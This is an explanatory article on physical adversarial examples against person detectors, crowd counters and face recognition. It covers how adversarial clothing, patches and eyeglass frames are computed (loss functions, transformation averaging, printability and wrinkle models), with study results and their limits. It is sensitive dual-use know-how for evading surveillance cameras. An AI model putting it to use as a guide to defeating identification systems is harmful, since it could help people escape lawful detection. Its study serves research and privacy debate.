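# Physical adversarial examples against person detection and face recognition: how adversarial clothing and eyewear work, how they are tested, and the privacy of the people in the tests

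## How cameras find, count and recognise people, and what an adversarial object does

A physical adversarial example is a real object with a pattern computed to make a computer vision model err when a camera films it. The object may be a T-shirt, a pair of glasses, a hat, a mask or a printed sheet of cardboard. Passers-by see an odd-looking print, but the software may fail to detect the wearer or may identify them as someone else.

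*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, traces the subject to a 2014 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that deliberately altered images can mislead neural networks. Physical objects that mislead them came soon after. The survey's examples include patterned eyeglasses against face recognition (2016), a patch against person detection (2019) and a patch against crowd counting (2022).

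People make adversarial objects for different reasons. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three reasons for researchers to study such attacks: attackers may exploit the weakness, worst-case behaviour is worth knowing, and failures show where models still fall short of human ability. Other people want to avoid being watched. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a critical survey of seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear, Albert, Delano and colleagues regard the attacks as one way for individuals to resist surveillance. They report that advocates have approached several of them about using the techniques in high-risk settings, but concede that people evading the police could use the same objects. Someone who relies on an adversarial shirt in front of a police camera takes a risk that its designers never took in the laboratory. It therefore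 matters whether the objects work, for whom, and how the tests affect the people filmed in them.

"Work" needs a target, though. One camera may feed several models, and a pattern that defeats one of them can leave the others untouched.

### Person detection

Take a single frame of high-definition video, about two million pixels, that shows thirty people in a station concourse. One of them wears a T-shirt with a computed pattern. A person detector draws a box around each person and gives each box a confidence score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains how the original YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the first of a widely used family of detectors, arrives at that score. The network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, 98 in all, together with probabilities for 20 classes of object. For the class "person", the score is a product:

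confidence = P(person | object) × P(object) × IoU

The first factor is the probability that the object in the box, if there is one, is a person. The second is the probability that the box contains an object at all. The third, IoU ("intersection over union"), measures how well the predicted box fits the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. On live video nobody has drawn the true box, so the network estimates the last two factors. Since the score is a product, a pattern can lower it by lowering only one factor. With all three at 0.9, the score is 0.73. If P(object) drops to 0.3 and the others stay the same, the score is 0.24.

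Most detectors produce far more boxes than there are objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes the usual clean-up: a confidence threshold discards the low-scoring boxes, and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. Some newer models, such as the one in *YOLO26* (2025), output their final boxes without the duplicate-removal step. For someone wearing an adversarial shirt, the threshold is the step that matters. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) hid a person from a detector with a hand-held patch, which only had to push the scores of the boxes around that person below the threshold. The camera's operator sets that threshold, and a box that scores 0.24 is discarded at 0.5 but kept at 0.2.

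### Crowd counting

The simplest way to count a crowd is to count the detector's boxes, but then the detector's errors become errors in the count. AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* on video of the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. They lowered the detector's threshold from its default of 0.25 to 0.10, because the default threw away many correct boxes in dense frames. Even so, the boxes added up to only 28% of the true total across eight videos. In a ninth, with about 1,700 people in each frame, the detector found almost nobody. It missed people because their bodies hid one another, with no adversarial pattern involved. A model that marks heads as points did far better on the ninth video, though it was still off by about 390 people. On the other eight, it counted roughly twice as many people as were there.

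Many crowd-counting models estimate a density map instead of boxes. This is an image in which the pixel values for each person add up to one. To make the maps used for training, researchers set the pixel at the centre of each head to 1 and all others to 0, then blur the result with a Gaussian filter (*ANTHROPOS-V*, 2025). The blur spreads each 1 over neighbouring pixels without changing the total, so a map of thirty people still adds up to thirty. The trained model predicts a density map for each new frame, and the sum of its pixel values is the count (*L2HCount*, 2025).

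A density map has no separate detections and no confidence threshold, so a shirt cannot hide its wearer by lowering a detection score. But small errors add up when the map is summed to give a count. An error of 0.01 people per pixel over a region of 100 × 100 pixels changes the count by 100. In principle, one patterned object could therefore shift a count by far more than the one person carrying it.

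### Face recognition

Face recognition usually has its own sequence of stages, which Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. A face detector first locates the face. Alignment then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and other landmarks sit in standard positions. This step raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the last stage compares that vector with a stored one.

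da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, an essay that argues for abolishing the technology, gives the sizes for a typical current system. About two million pixel values enter. The detector marks five landmarks, alignment leaves 12,544 pixels (a square of 112 × 112), the network reduces these to 512 numbers, and the comparison yields a single similarity score. Whether the system reports a match depends on a threshold for that score.

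Unlocking a phone requires comparing the face at the camera with the one on file, while searching a crowd requires comparing each face with every face on a list. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that at least 13 police forces have used live face recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist of wanted people. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false alarms but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. At the settings that two of those forces use, independent testers put the chance of correctly identifying someone on the watchlist at 89%, and the chance of wrongly flagging someone else at no more than 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the list. About one listed person in nine therefore goes unrecognised even without adversarial glasses, so a single walk past such a camera in the glasses with no alert would prove very little about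 whether they work.

### Why a shirt need not hide a face

Back in the concourse, suppose the T-shirt works and the person detector misses its wearer. The detector returns 29 boxes, and a counter that relies on boxes reports 29 people. A density-map counter may well still report 30, because the wearer's head is in plain view. Face recognition can also still identify the wearer, because the face detector responds to faces and the 112 × 112 square that reaches the recognition network contains no part of the shirt. If the person wears adversarial eyeglass frames instead, they are still detected and counted, and only their face vector is wrong.

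The toolbox *Advbox* (2020) includes an attack on FaceNet, a face recognition model, and a separate "stealth T-shirt" attack on an object detector. Face recognition systems can also be attacked at more than one stage. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) attacks only the face detector, using patches that lower the scores of correct face boxes so that no faces reach the recognition stage.

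*Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) describes one exception, a monitoring system for mass gatherings in which one person detector supplies both the crowd count and the image crops for the face search. In such a system, a shirt that suppresses the wearer's detection box also removes their face from the search. The wearer cannot tell from the street which arrangement a camera system uses.

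Researchers have also attacked thermal cameras, systems that combine visible and infrared images, and trackers, which follow a person from frame to frame. Adversarial objects now include clothing with heat-activated patterns that the wearer can switch on. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) survey these attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*. They point out that a result from an ordinary colour camera may be weak evidence about a system that also uses thermal images at night.

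### Terms for attacks and tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to cause such errors, which a person holds, wears or sticks on a surface. An attacker may want to dodge face recognition, which means not being recognised as oneself (Kilany and Mahfouz call this obfuscation), or to impersonate someone, which means being recognised as a particular other person. Impersonation is generally harder because the face vector has to land close to the chosen person's stored vector, whereas dodging only requires it to move away from the wearer's own.

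Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate how each change to the pattern would change the output. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that this is common in practice, since companies seldom publish their models' parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access but may send images to the target and observe its outputs, or build the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. A pattern transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Anyone who buys a patterned shirt to wear past an unknown camera depends entirely on transfer.

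In a digital test, software inserts the pattern into existing images. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), for example, a program pastes the patch onto the centre of a person's bounding box with a probability of one half, scaled to half the box's shorter side. In a physical test, somebody makes the object, wears or places it, and films it. The printer, distance, angle, light and camera noise can all make the filmed pattern differ from the computed one, and *AdvScene* (2026) names all of them as obstacles. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still describes existing methods as often struggling in difficult real-world conditions.

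### Attack success rate and average precision

Studies mostly report two measures, attack success rate (ASR) and average precision (AP). ASR is the share of test images or video frames in which the attack succeeds. AP summarises a detector's accuracy over all thresholds, so a lower AP means a stronger attack.

In a hypothetical example, a camera records ten frames of one person walking towards it. Without a patterned shirt, the person gets a detection score of 0.9 in every frame. The detector also detects a coat stand as a person in two frames, with a score of 0.55. With shirt A, the person's score is 0.8 in four frames and 0.3 in the other six. With shirt B, the score is also 0.8 in four frames, but the detector produces no box on the person in the other six.

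| | ASR at threshold 0.5 | ASR at threshold 0.25 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patterned shirt | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Shirt A | 60% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Shirt B | 60% | 60% | 0.40 |

The ASR column for 0.5 gives the share of frames missed, six out of ten. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out the longer calculation for AP. First, we rank the boxes from all ten frames by score. A box is correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds a set value. Going down the list, we track precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all true appearances found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each level of recall is the highest reached at that level or any higher one.

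For shirt A, the first four boxes are correct, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.4. The two coat-stand boxes come next, followed by the six weak but correct boxes. By the end, 10 of the 12 boxes are correct, which gives a precision of 0.83 for the rest of the recall range. The area is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.83, or 0.90. For shirt B, neither recall nor AP exceeds 0.4. Two shirts can therefore have the same ASR at one threshold but very different AP. Without the coat-stand boxes, shirt A would have left AP at 1.00 even though it hid its wearer in six frames out of ten at that threshold.

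Definitions of success also vary, so the same percentage from two studies may measure very different things. Wei and colleagues count only people whom the detector found before the attack, so that its ordinary misses are not counted as successes for the pattern. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a stricter definition of success, under which the attack fails in an image if any predicted box overlaps the person even slightly. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, measures how often a patch causes a detection on the patch itself with a confidence above 0.30.

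Glasses that defeat face recognition in most frames of a video may still fail to hide the wearer's identity. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a programme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition on whole video clips. A clip counts as a miss only if no part of it produces the right name above the threshold. The programme does not cover evasion, so it has no results for adversarial glasses. Under its scoring rule, though, glasses that defeated the match in nine frames out of ten, a 90% success rate by frame, would still fail if the tenth frame produced the wearer's name above the threshold.

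## How a pattern is computed to survive printing and filming

A computer program makes an adversarial pattern by changing the colours of a digital image a little at a time and checking how the target model responds. The camera films a print of that image, on paper or cloth, in whatever light is present, so the program has to allow for how printing and filming change the colours.

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured this problem for faces. The researchers first let a program alter any pixel of a face photograph. Every attempt at dodging and at impersonation fooled the recognition network, with 20 people in each test. The changes averaged 1.7 per pixel on a colour scale of 0 to 255, probably too faint to see. But printing such changes and scanning them back in introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, over thirteen times as large as the changes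 themselves. The researchers concluded that the faint changes would probably fail in practice, and confined later patterns to eyeglass frames, where they could change the colours as much as they liked.

A pattern can survive a large average colour error. If a printer darkens every colour equally, for example, the contrasts that mislead the model may remain. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which faint changes on a printed page fooled a classifier when someone photographed the page almost straight on with a phone. Such patterns tend to fail when the viewpoint and light vary.

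Even an expensive printer does not reproduce a digital pattern exactly. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed the prints with three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed from the digital original. That figure counts even the slightest difference, but the largest difference in each print averaged 221 out of a possible 255. The cameras also add noise. When nothing in the scene changed, 78% of pixels still differed between photographs taken 30 seconds apart.

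### The basic loop

The procedure that Thys and colleagues used for their hand-held patch is typical:

1. Fill a digital patch with random colours.
2. Run the detector on photographs of people, and paste the patch at a fixed position relative to each box it draws.
3. Run the detector again on the altered photographs.
4. Compute a loss, a single number that falls as the attack improves.
5. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value of the patch (the gradient), move every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2 with the new patch and more photographs.

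The detector itself stays the same throughout. In its simplest form, the update in step 5 is:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

If a pixel has a red value of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 0.02 lower that value to 0.59. Sharif and colleagues ran at most 300 such rounds because further ones brought little improvement.

Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internals, so this is a white-box attack. Every operation between the patch and the loss must also be differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in the input alters the output. Rotating or brightening a patch is differentiable, but a real printer or camera is not, so the program has to use a mathematical approximation of it.

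The detector draws the boxes in step 2, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. An attacker could therefore train the patch on footage from the place they intend to walk through. Thys and colleagues presume this would work better than using a general collection of photographs, though they did not test it.

### The objective

Most methods minimise some version of the following expression:

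(1/N) Σᵢ E_t[ L(xᵢ, t(δ)) ] + α · TV(δ) + β · NPS(δ)

Here δ is the pattern, x₁ to x_N are the training images, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change in brightness. L is the attack loss for image xᵢ with the transformed pattern pasted in, and E_t averages this loss over the transformations. TV (total variation) and NPS (the non-printability score) are penalties for patterns that a printer or camera would reproduce badly. The weights α and β set how much the penalties count relative to the attack loss.

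The attack loss depends on the target. Against a person detector, Thys and colleagues had most success minimising the highest object score in the image. If that score falls below the threshold, so do all the others. When they minimised a score that included the class "person", one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear instead. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the highest person score among the boxes that overlap the wearer.

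For face recognition, Sharif and colleagues used a loss that is low when the network assigns the image to a given person and high otherwise. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone minimises this loss for that person's identity, and one who wants to avoid being recognised maximises it for their own.

Averaging over images keeps the pattern from depending on the details of one photograph. The choice of images also determines who can use the pattern. Sharif and colleagues computed each pair of frames from photographs of its intended wearer, so each pair was specific to that person. A patch trained on photographs of many people is meant to work for anyone who holds it.

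### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues introduced and named expectation over transformation, a method of searching for a pattern that works well on average across a range of conditions the attacker chooses. The program can't evaluate every rotation, size and light level, so it estimates the average from a new random sample at each step.

In an invented example, shirt pattern A lowers the wearer's detection score to 0.05 when seen straight on, but the score is 0.85 when the shirt tilts and 0.75 in dim light. Pattern B gives scores of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 in the same conditions. A program that tested only the first condition would choose A. One that averaged the scores over all three would choose B, because its average is 0.35 and A's is 0.55. B also keeps the score below a detection threshold of 0.5 in all three conditions.

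To test the method, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images so that a classifier would mistake each for a randomly chosen object. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on average across 1,000 random transformations of each image, and 83.4% of the time on simulated three-dimensional objects. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59. The turtle's success rate was close to that of the simulated objects, but the baseball's was much lower, so simulation did not consistently predict physical results even for rigid objects.

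The ranges are a matter of choice, and they differ between studies:

| | Athalye and colleagues, flat images | Athalye and colleagues, 3D-printed objects | Xu and colleagues, T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | 0.9 to 1.4 times | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 units | 0.5 to 2 times |
| Brightness added | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Brightness or contrast multiplied | not varied | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
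| Colour error | not varied | random, by channel | learned map |
| Blur | none | none | average over a 5-pixel window |

A pattern that has to work across a wider range of conditions must satisfy more constraints. Athalye and colleagues found that wider ranges generally require larger, more visible changes, and that no pattern can survive if the range is wide enough. The method also doesn't guarantee that a pattern will work outside the chosen range. For example, Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way during training, so the training did not cover a patch tilted by 40 degrees.

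### Total variation

Left to itself, the optimisation tends to produce something like coloured static, with neighbouring pixels in sharply different colours. Cameras blur such detail. Sharif and colleagues therefore added total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σ √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

For each pixel, the formula takes the difference from the pixel below and the difference from the pixel to the right, squares both, adds them and takes the square root. The results for all pixels are then summed. Here are three patches of 3 × 3 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a missing neighbour at the border counts as no difference:

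| | Chequered | One edge | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Middle row | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Bottom row | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Total variation | 9.66 | 3 | 3 |

In the chequered patch, four pixels differ by 1 from both neighbours and contribute √2 each, or 5.66 in total. Another four have only one neighbour and contribute 1 each. The bottom right pixel has none and contributes nothing. In the patch with one edge, each row changes once, by 1. In the gradual patch, each row changes twice, by 0.5. These two patches have the same total, so the penalty does not rule out sharp edges. It mainly discourages colours that keep switching back and forth, and large blocks of strong colour add little to it.

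When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 3, their pattern's success rate fell from 82% to 74% in digital tests but rose from 51% to 57% on a real T-shirt. Choosing between these two weights by digital results alone would therefore have produced the less effective shirt.

A penalty weight chosen in one study may not suit another, because studies scale the penalty differently. Thys and colleagues sum the penalty over all pixels, while *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides the sum by the number of pixels. Without that division, a higher-resolution patch can incur a larger penalty for the same design.

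### Printable colours

No printer can reproduce every colour that a screen can show. To find out which colours were available, Sharif and colleagues printed a large palette, photographed it and extracted more than 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to a representative 30. The non-printability score of a pixel p is the product of its distances from these colours c₁ to c₃₀:

NPS(p) = |p − c₁| × |p − c₂| × … × |p − c₃₀|

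If the pixel matches one of the printable colours exactly, one factor is zero and so is the score. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. But because a pixel's score is the product of thirty distances, a pixel at a distance of 0.5 from every printable colour would score about one billionth, practically the same as a perfect match. Thys and colleagues use only the distance to the nearest printable colour, which would be 0.5 in this case.

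The score's accuracy depends on the list of colours used to compute it. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, a study of decals on vehicle roofs, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) object that researchers usually use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer. They unfairly include Sharif and colleagues in this criticism, but it applies to anyone who borrows a list. When Shrestha and colleagues printed 216 colours and scanned them, the typical error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid than requested.

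Another approach is to learn a colour map. Xu and colleagues printed 960 colour cells on a T-shirt, photographed them with a phone and fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the photographed colour from the digital one. They apply this formula in the loop, before the pattern reaches the detector. If the program picks a bright red that the shirt can only show as a dull brick colour, the detector gets the brick colour, so picking the brighter red has no benefit. The map also removes the need to choose a weight for the non-printability score, which Xu and colleagues found difficult. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, uses a small neural network as its colour map.

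Sharif and colleagues combined the two ideas. They applied the penalty while computing the pattern, then used a colour map just before printing to find the digital value that would print closest to the colour they wanted.

A colour map applies only to the printer, material, camera and light used for the calibration photograph. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so no single map would have been right for all of them. Instead, they added random colour errors to the transformations. They expected that a more precise model of the printer would have allowed fainter patterns.

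### Colour mixing at a distance

A camera pixel records the average colour of a small area of the scene. The further away the pattern is, the larger that area becomes. Shrestha and colleagues give a formula for the number of pattern pixels, measured along one side, that fall within one camera pixel:

ρ = R × g / s

R is the number of pattern pixels along one side of the patch, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width in metres that one camera pixel covers. Suppose a patch 0.4 m wide has 400 pixels along each side, and its wearer is 1.7 m tall and fills 170 pixels of the image from head to foot. Each camera pixel then covers 0.01 m, so ρ, the number of pattern pixels across one camera pixel, is 10, and each camera pixel blends 100 pattern pixels (10 × 10) into one colour. At twice the distance, it blends 400. A fine black-and-white chequered pattern would appear plain grey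 in the image.

Resizing the image in software mixes colours in the same way. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to prevent this by building the patch from superpixels, which are larger areas of uniform colour. In each round, a standard clustering method groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour, and every pixel takes the average colour of its group. The patch then goes through the usual random transformations and into the detector. The gradient passes back through the clustering step, so the program can adjust both the colours and the boundaries of the groups.

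Patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels had little effect on the detector, and going beyond that number brought no clear improvement. The best patch had 3,600. In digital tests on photographs of pedestrians, it reduced the average precision of YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, from 100% to 16.28%. The patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it to 24.97%. Clustering a patch only after training gave 30.64%, so the benefit came from using superpixels during training.

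The advantage was smaller against seven detectors that the patches were not made for. Superpixels usually helped a little, but on one of these detectors, YOLOv5s, the older patch was stronger. In tests with cardboard cut-outs at 2 to 9 m, the superpixel patches did better at most distances, though every patch tended to weaken as the camera moved away. The size of the superpixels may explain this weakening. If 3,600 superpixels were equal squares on a patch 0.4 m wide, each would measure less than 7 mm across. In the example above, one camera pixel covers 10 mm, so it would still blend neighbouring superpixels.

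### What the objective leaves out

The usual transformations simulate only a camera's noise and blur. A real camera also sharpens the image, corrects its colours and compresses it. Camera makers build much of this processing into hardware that outsiders cannot inspect, so the program cannot compute a gradient through it. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that fooled a classifier through one camera's processing or lens more than 90% of the time, but did not affect other cameras with the same classifier. The attacks were designed to work on only one camera, but they show that a pattern that works through one phone may fail through another.

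Some researchers use a neural network to imitate the camera when computing a pattern. Wei et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, adjusted the network's settings to weaken the patch while optimising the patch to remain effective. They report that the resulting patch hid people from detectors in images from two cameras and four smartphones. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, found that simulated patterns commonly look different from real ones at a distance, so the pattern is optimised for an appearance that the camera does not record.

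Rotation and scaling describe a sheet of cardboard well, but a shirt creases and stretches as its wearer moves. Xu and colleagues modelled this with a warping method called thin plate splines. According to *VFACamou* (2026), most physical attacks are still designed for objects that hold their shape, and they adapt poorly to people, whose appearance changes with pose, clothing and viewpoint. The brightness changes in the table above apply to the whole pattern at once, so they do not account for a shadow across half of a shirt or an arm that hides part of the print.

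Modelling more physical detail does not guarantee success. Shrestha and colleagues accounted for measured inks, surface reflections and the limits of camera resolution when computing their decals, yet the printed decals never succeeded when photographed on model cars. With so few trials, the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%, so the result is compatible with the 12.1% that their simulation predicted.

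Biton and colleagues compute the pattern without simulation. They project it onto the real object, photograph the result, update the pattern and project it again, so every round includes the effects of the actual light, surface and camera. The target must stay still in front of a projector, so the method can work on a parked car but not on someone walking through a station.

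## Patches, T-shirts and full garments against person detectors

A person detector is hard to fool because it covers each person with hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, as Wu, Lim and colleagues explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), a study of adversarial posters and sweatshirts. The detector then removes duplicates and keeps the box with the highest score. If a pattern suppresses only that box, the next best takes its place, so the pattern has to push every candidate's score below the detection threshold.

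### The hand-held patch

Thys and colleagues attempted this with a printed sheet of cardboard about 40 cm square, which a person holds in front of the body. Their target was YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family. Because their loss was the highest object score in the image, each update worked on whichever candidate was still the strongest. They compared this loss with two alternatives on photographs from Inria, a public collection of pedestrian pictures, at a detection threshold of 0.4:

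| Patch pasted onto each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the "person" class score | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower the product of class and object scores | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower the object score | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is true by definition, because the researchers used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. Random noise hid about one person in eight, so part of any patch's effect comes from covering the body.

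These are digital results. The researchers also printed the patch and filmed it in use. They report that it "seems to work quite well" but give no success rate, number of wearers or control. Holding it in the right position mattered because training had always placed it at the centre of the body. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. The researchers suggested that the patch could be printed on a T-shirt if cloth were simulated well enough.

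### The T-shirt and its wrinkles

A shirt bends the pattern differently in every frame. To find out how, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. Software located the points where the squares meet, up to 128 of them in a grid of 8 × 16. For each pair of frames, the procedure then went as follows:

1. A person marks the four corners of the printed area by hand in both frames.
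2. The program uses these corners to line up the two frames, which removes the effect of the changed viewpoint.
3. It pairs each checkerboard point in one frame with the nearest point in the other, and discards pairs that are too far apart.
4. It fits a smooth deformation, called a thin plate spline, that carries the points of the first frame to their partners in the second.

The name comes from a thin sheet of metal that bends smoothly when someone pushes it at a few points. For a pixel at position p = (x, y), the spline gives the displacement in one direction as

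Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σᵢ cᵢ U(|p − pᵢ|), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms can shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern. The sum bends it, with each checkerboard point pᵢ contributing an amount that depends on its distance from the pixel. The program solves a set of linear equations for the coefficients, once for horizontal and once for vertical displacement.

In an invented example, the centre of a square of cloth slides 1 cm to the right while its four corners stay still. With half a side as the unit of distance, the equations give a₀ = 1.33 and coefficients of −0.12 for each corner and 0.48 for the centre. The spline moves a point halfway between the centre and the middle of a side by 0.76 cm, and the middle of that side by 0.37 cm. No combination of rotation and scaling could move the centre while keeping all four corners still.

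Xu and colleagues recorded 40 short videos (2,003 frames). They computed the pattern from 30 of the videos and kept the other 10 for the digital test. For the physical test, they printed the pattern on a white T-shirt and filmed 24 more videos (928 frames) with an iPhone X. Two or three people walk in each video, and one of them wears the shirt. Some of these videos show people and places that were not in the training videos.

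The detection threshold was 0.7. Both target detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothes at that threshold, so ordinary misses explain very little of the result. But 0.7 is a high threshold, and a wearer who scores 0.6 counts as hidden even though a detector set to 0.5 would still find them.

The researchers compared their shirt with two others. One carried the patch by Thys and colleagues, recomputed at the same size from the new videos. The researchers made the other with their own method, but without the thin plate spline.

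| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without the spline | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with the spline | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The two lower rows are the more informative comparison because they differ only in the wrinkle model. The wrinkle model added 20 percentage points against YOLOv2 on camera. The older patch, designed for stiff cardboard, did badly on cloth at 18%, but this result doesn't measure how well it works on cardboard. The physical test didn't include a shirt with an arbitrary busy print, so it can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of any loud design.

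Against YOLOv2, the full method succeeded in 64% of frames indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% in the new scenes. The researchers attribute the weaker outdoor result to changing light. The pattern did better in the new scenes than outdoors, so it evidently did not depend on the people and places in its training videos.

### Where the T-shirt failed

Five other people, two women and three men, wore the shirt in further tests against YOLOv2. The shirt worked well at angles up to about 20 degrees from straight on and at distances up to about 4 m from the camera. At 30 degrees the success rate fell sharply because the body hid part of the pattern. Beyond 7 m the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

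Posture mattered too, even with the camera looking straight at the wearer from 1 to 2 m away:

| Posture | Without the spline | With the spline |
|---|---|---|
| Running in place | 52% | 63% |
| Crouching | 27% | 53% |
| Sitting | 26% | 32% |

The wrinkle model nearly doubled the success rate for crouching but did little for sitting. A spline can describe how cloth folds, but it cannot restore parts of the print hidden from the camera. The attack also eventually failed as wearers covered more of the print with a hand. Busy surroundings were less of a problem, with success rates of 73% in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crowded crossroads.

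To stay hidden, a wearer would therefore have to face the camera, stand nearby and keep their arms out of the way, which few people can do if they have not noticed the camera.

### One pattern against two detectors

The wearer would also need to know which detector the camera uses. Xu and colleagues found in digital tests that a shirt computed for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN succeeded against the other only 10% to 13% of the time, so they computed a pattern against both at once.

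The obvious method is to minimise the average of the two losses, but the program can then make easy progress on the weaker detector and neglect the stronger. Xu and colleagues used a min-max method instead, which gives more weight to the detector that the pattern has not yet fooled:

min over δ, max over w: Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/N)² + λ · TV(δ)

Here φᵢ is the average attack loss on detector i, N is the number of detectors, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. TV is the smoothness penalty on the pattern δ, and λ is its weight. The middle term keeps the weights wᵢ close to equal, more strongly when γ is large.

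Suppose the current pattern leaves a loss of 0.2 on one detector and 0.8 on the other. With γ = 1, the value used in the study, the best weights for the "max" step are 0.2 and 0.8. The next update to the pattern then mainly targets the detector that still finds the wearer.

| Digital success rate | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for that detector alone | 74% | 61% |
| Both detectors, average loss | 60% | 32% |
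| Both detectors, min-max | 53% | 47% |

The min-max pattern performs more evenly across the two detectors it was made for, but it does worse on each than a pattern made for that detector alone. These figures do not show how it would do against a third detector.

### The invisibility cloak

Wu and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Facebook AI, made transfer their main subject. Their loss counts every candidate box instead of only the strongest:

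L = Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Sᵢ is the detector's raw score for candidate box i, and a positive score counts as a detection. Four boxes with scores of 1.0, 0.2, −0.9 and −3.0 contribute 4, 1.44, 0.01 and 0 to the loss. The loss therefore comes mostly from boxes that would count as detections or nearly so, and a box already far below the threshold adds nothing. The researchers averaged this loss over random transformations and 10,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and added a small smoothness penalty.

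The digital results included plain grey patches as a control. The table gives average precision for the class "person", where a lower value means a stronger attack:

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Computed for Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
| Computed for YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |

The patch made for YOLOv2 reduced Faster R-CNN's detection performance slightly more than the patch made for Faster R-CNN did. More than half of that drop also occurs with a grey rectangle, so it comes from covering people's bodies. Without the grey control, a reader would attribute the whole drop to the pattern and overestimate how well it transfers between detectors.

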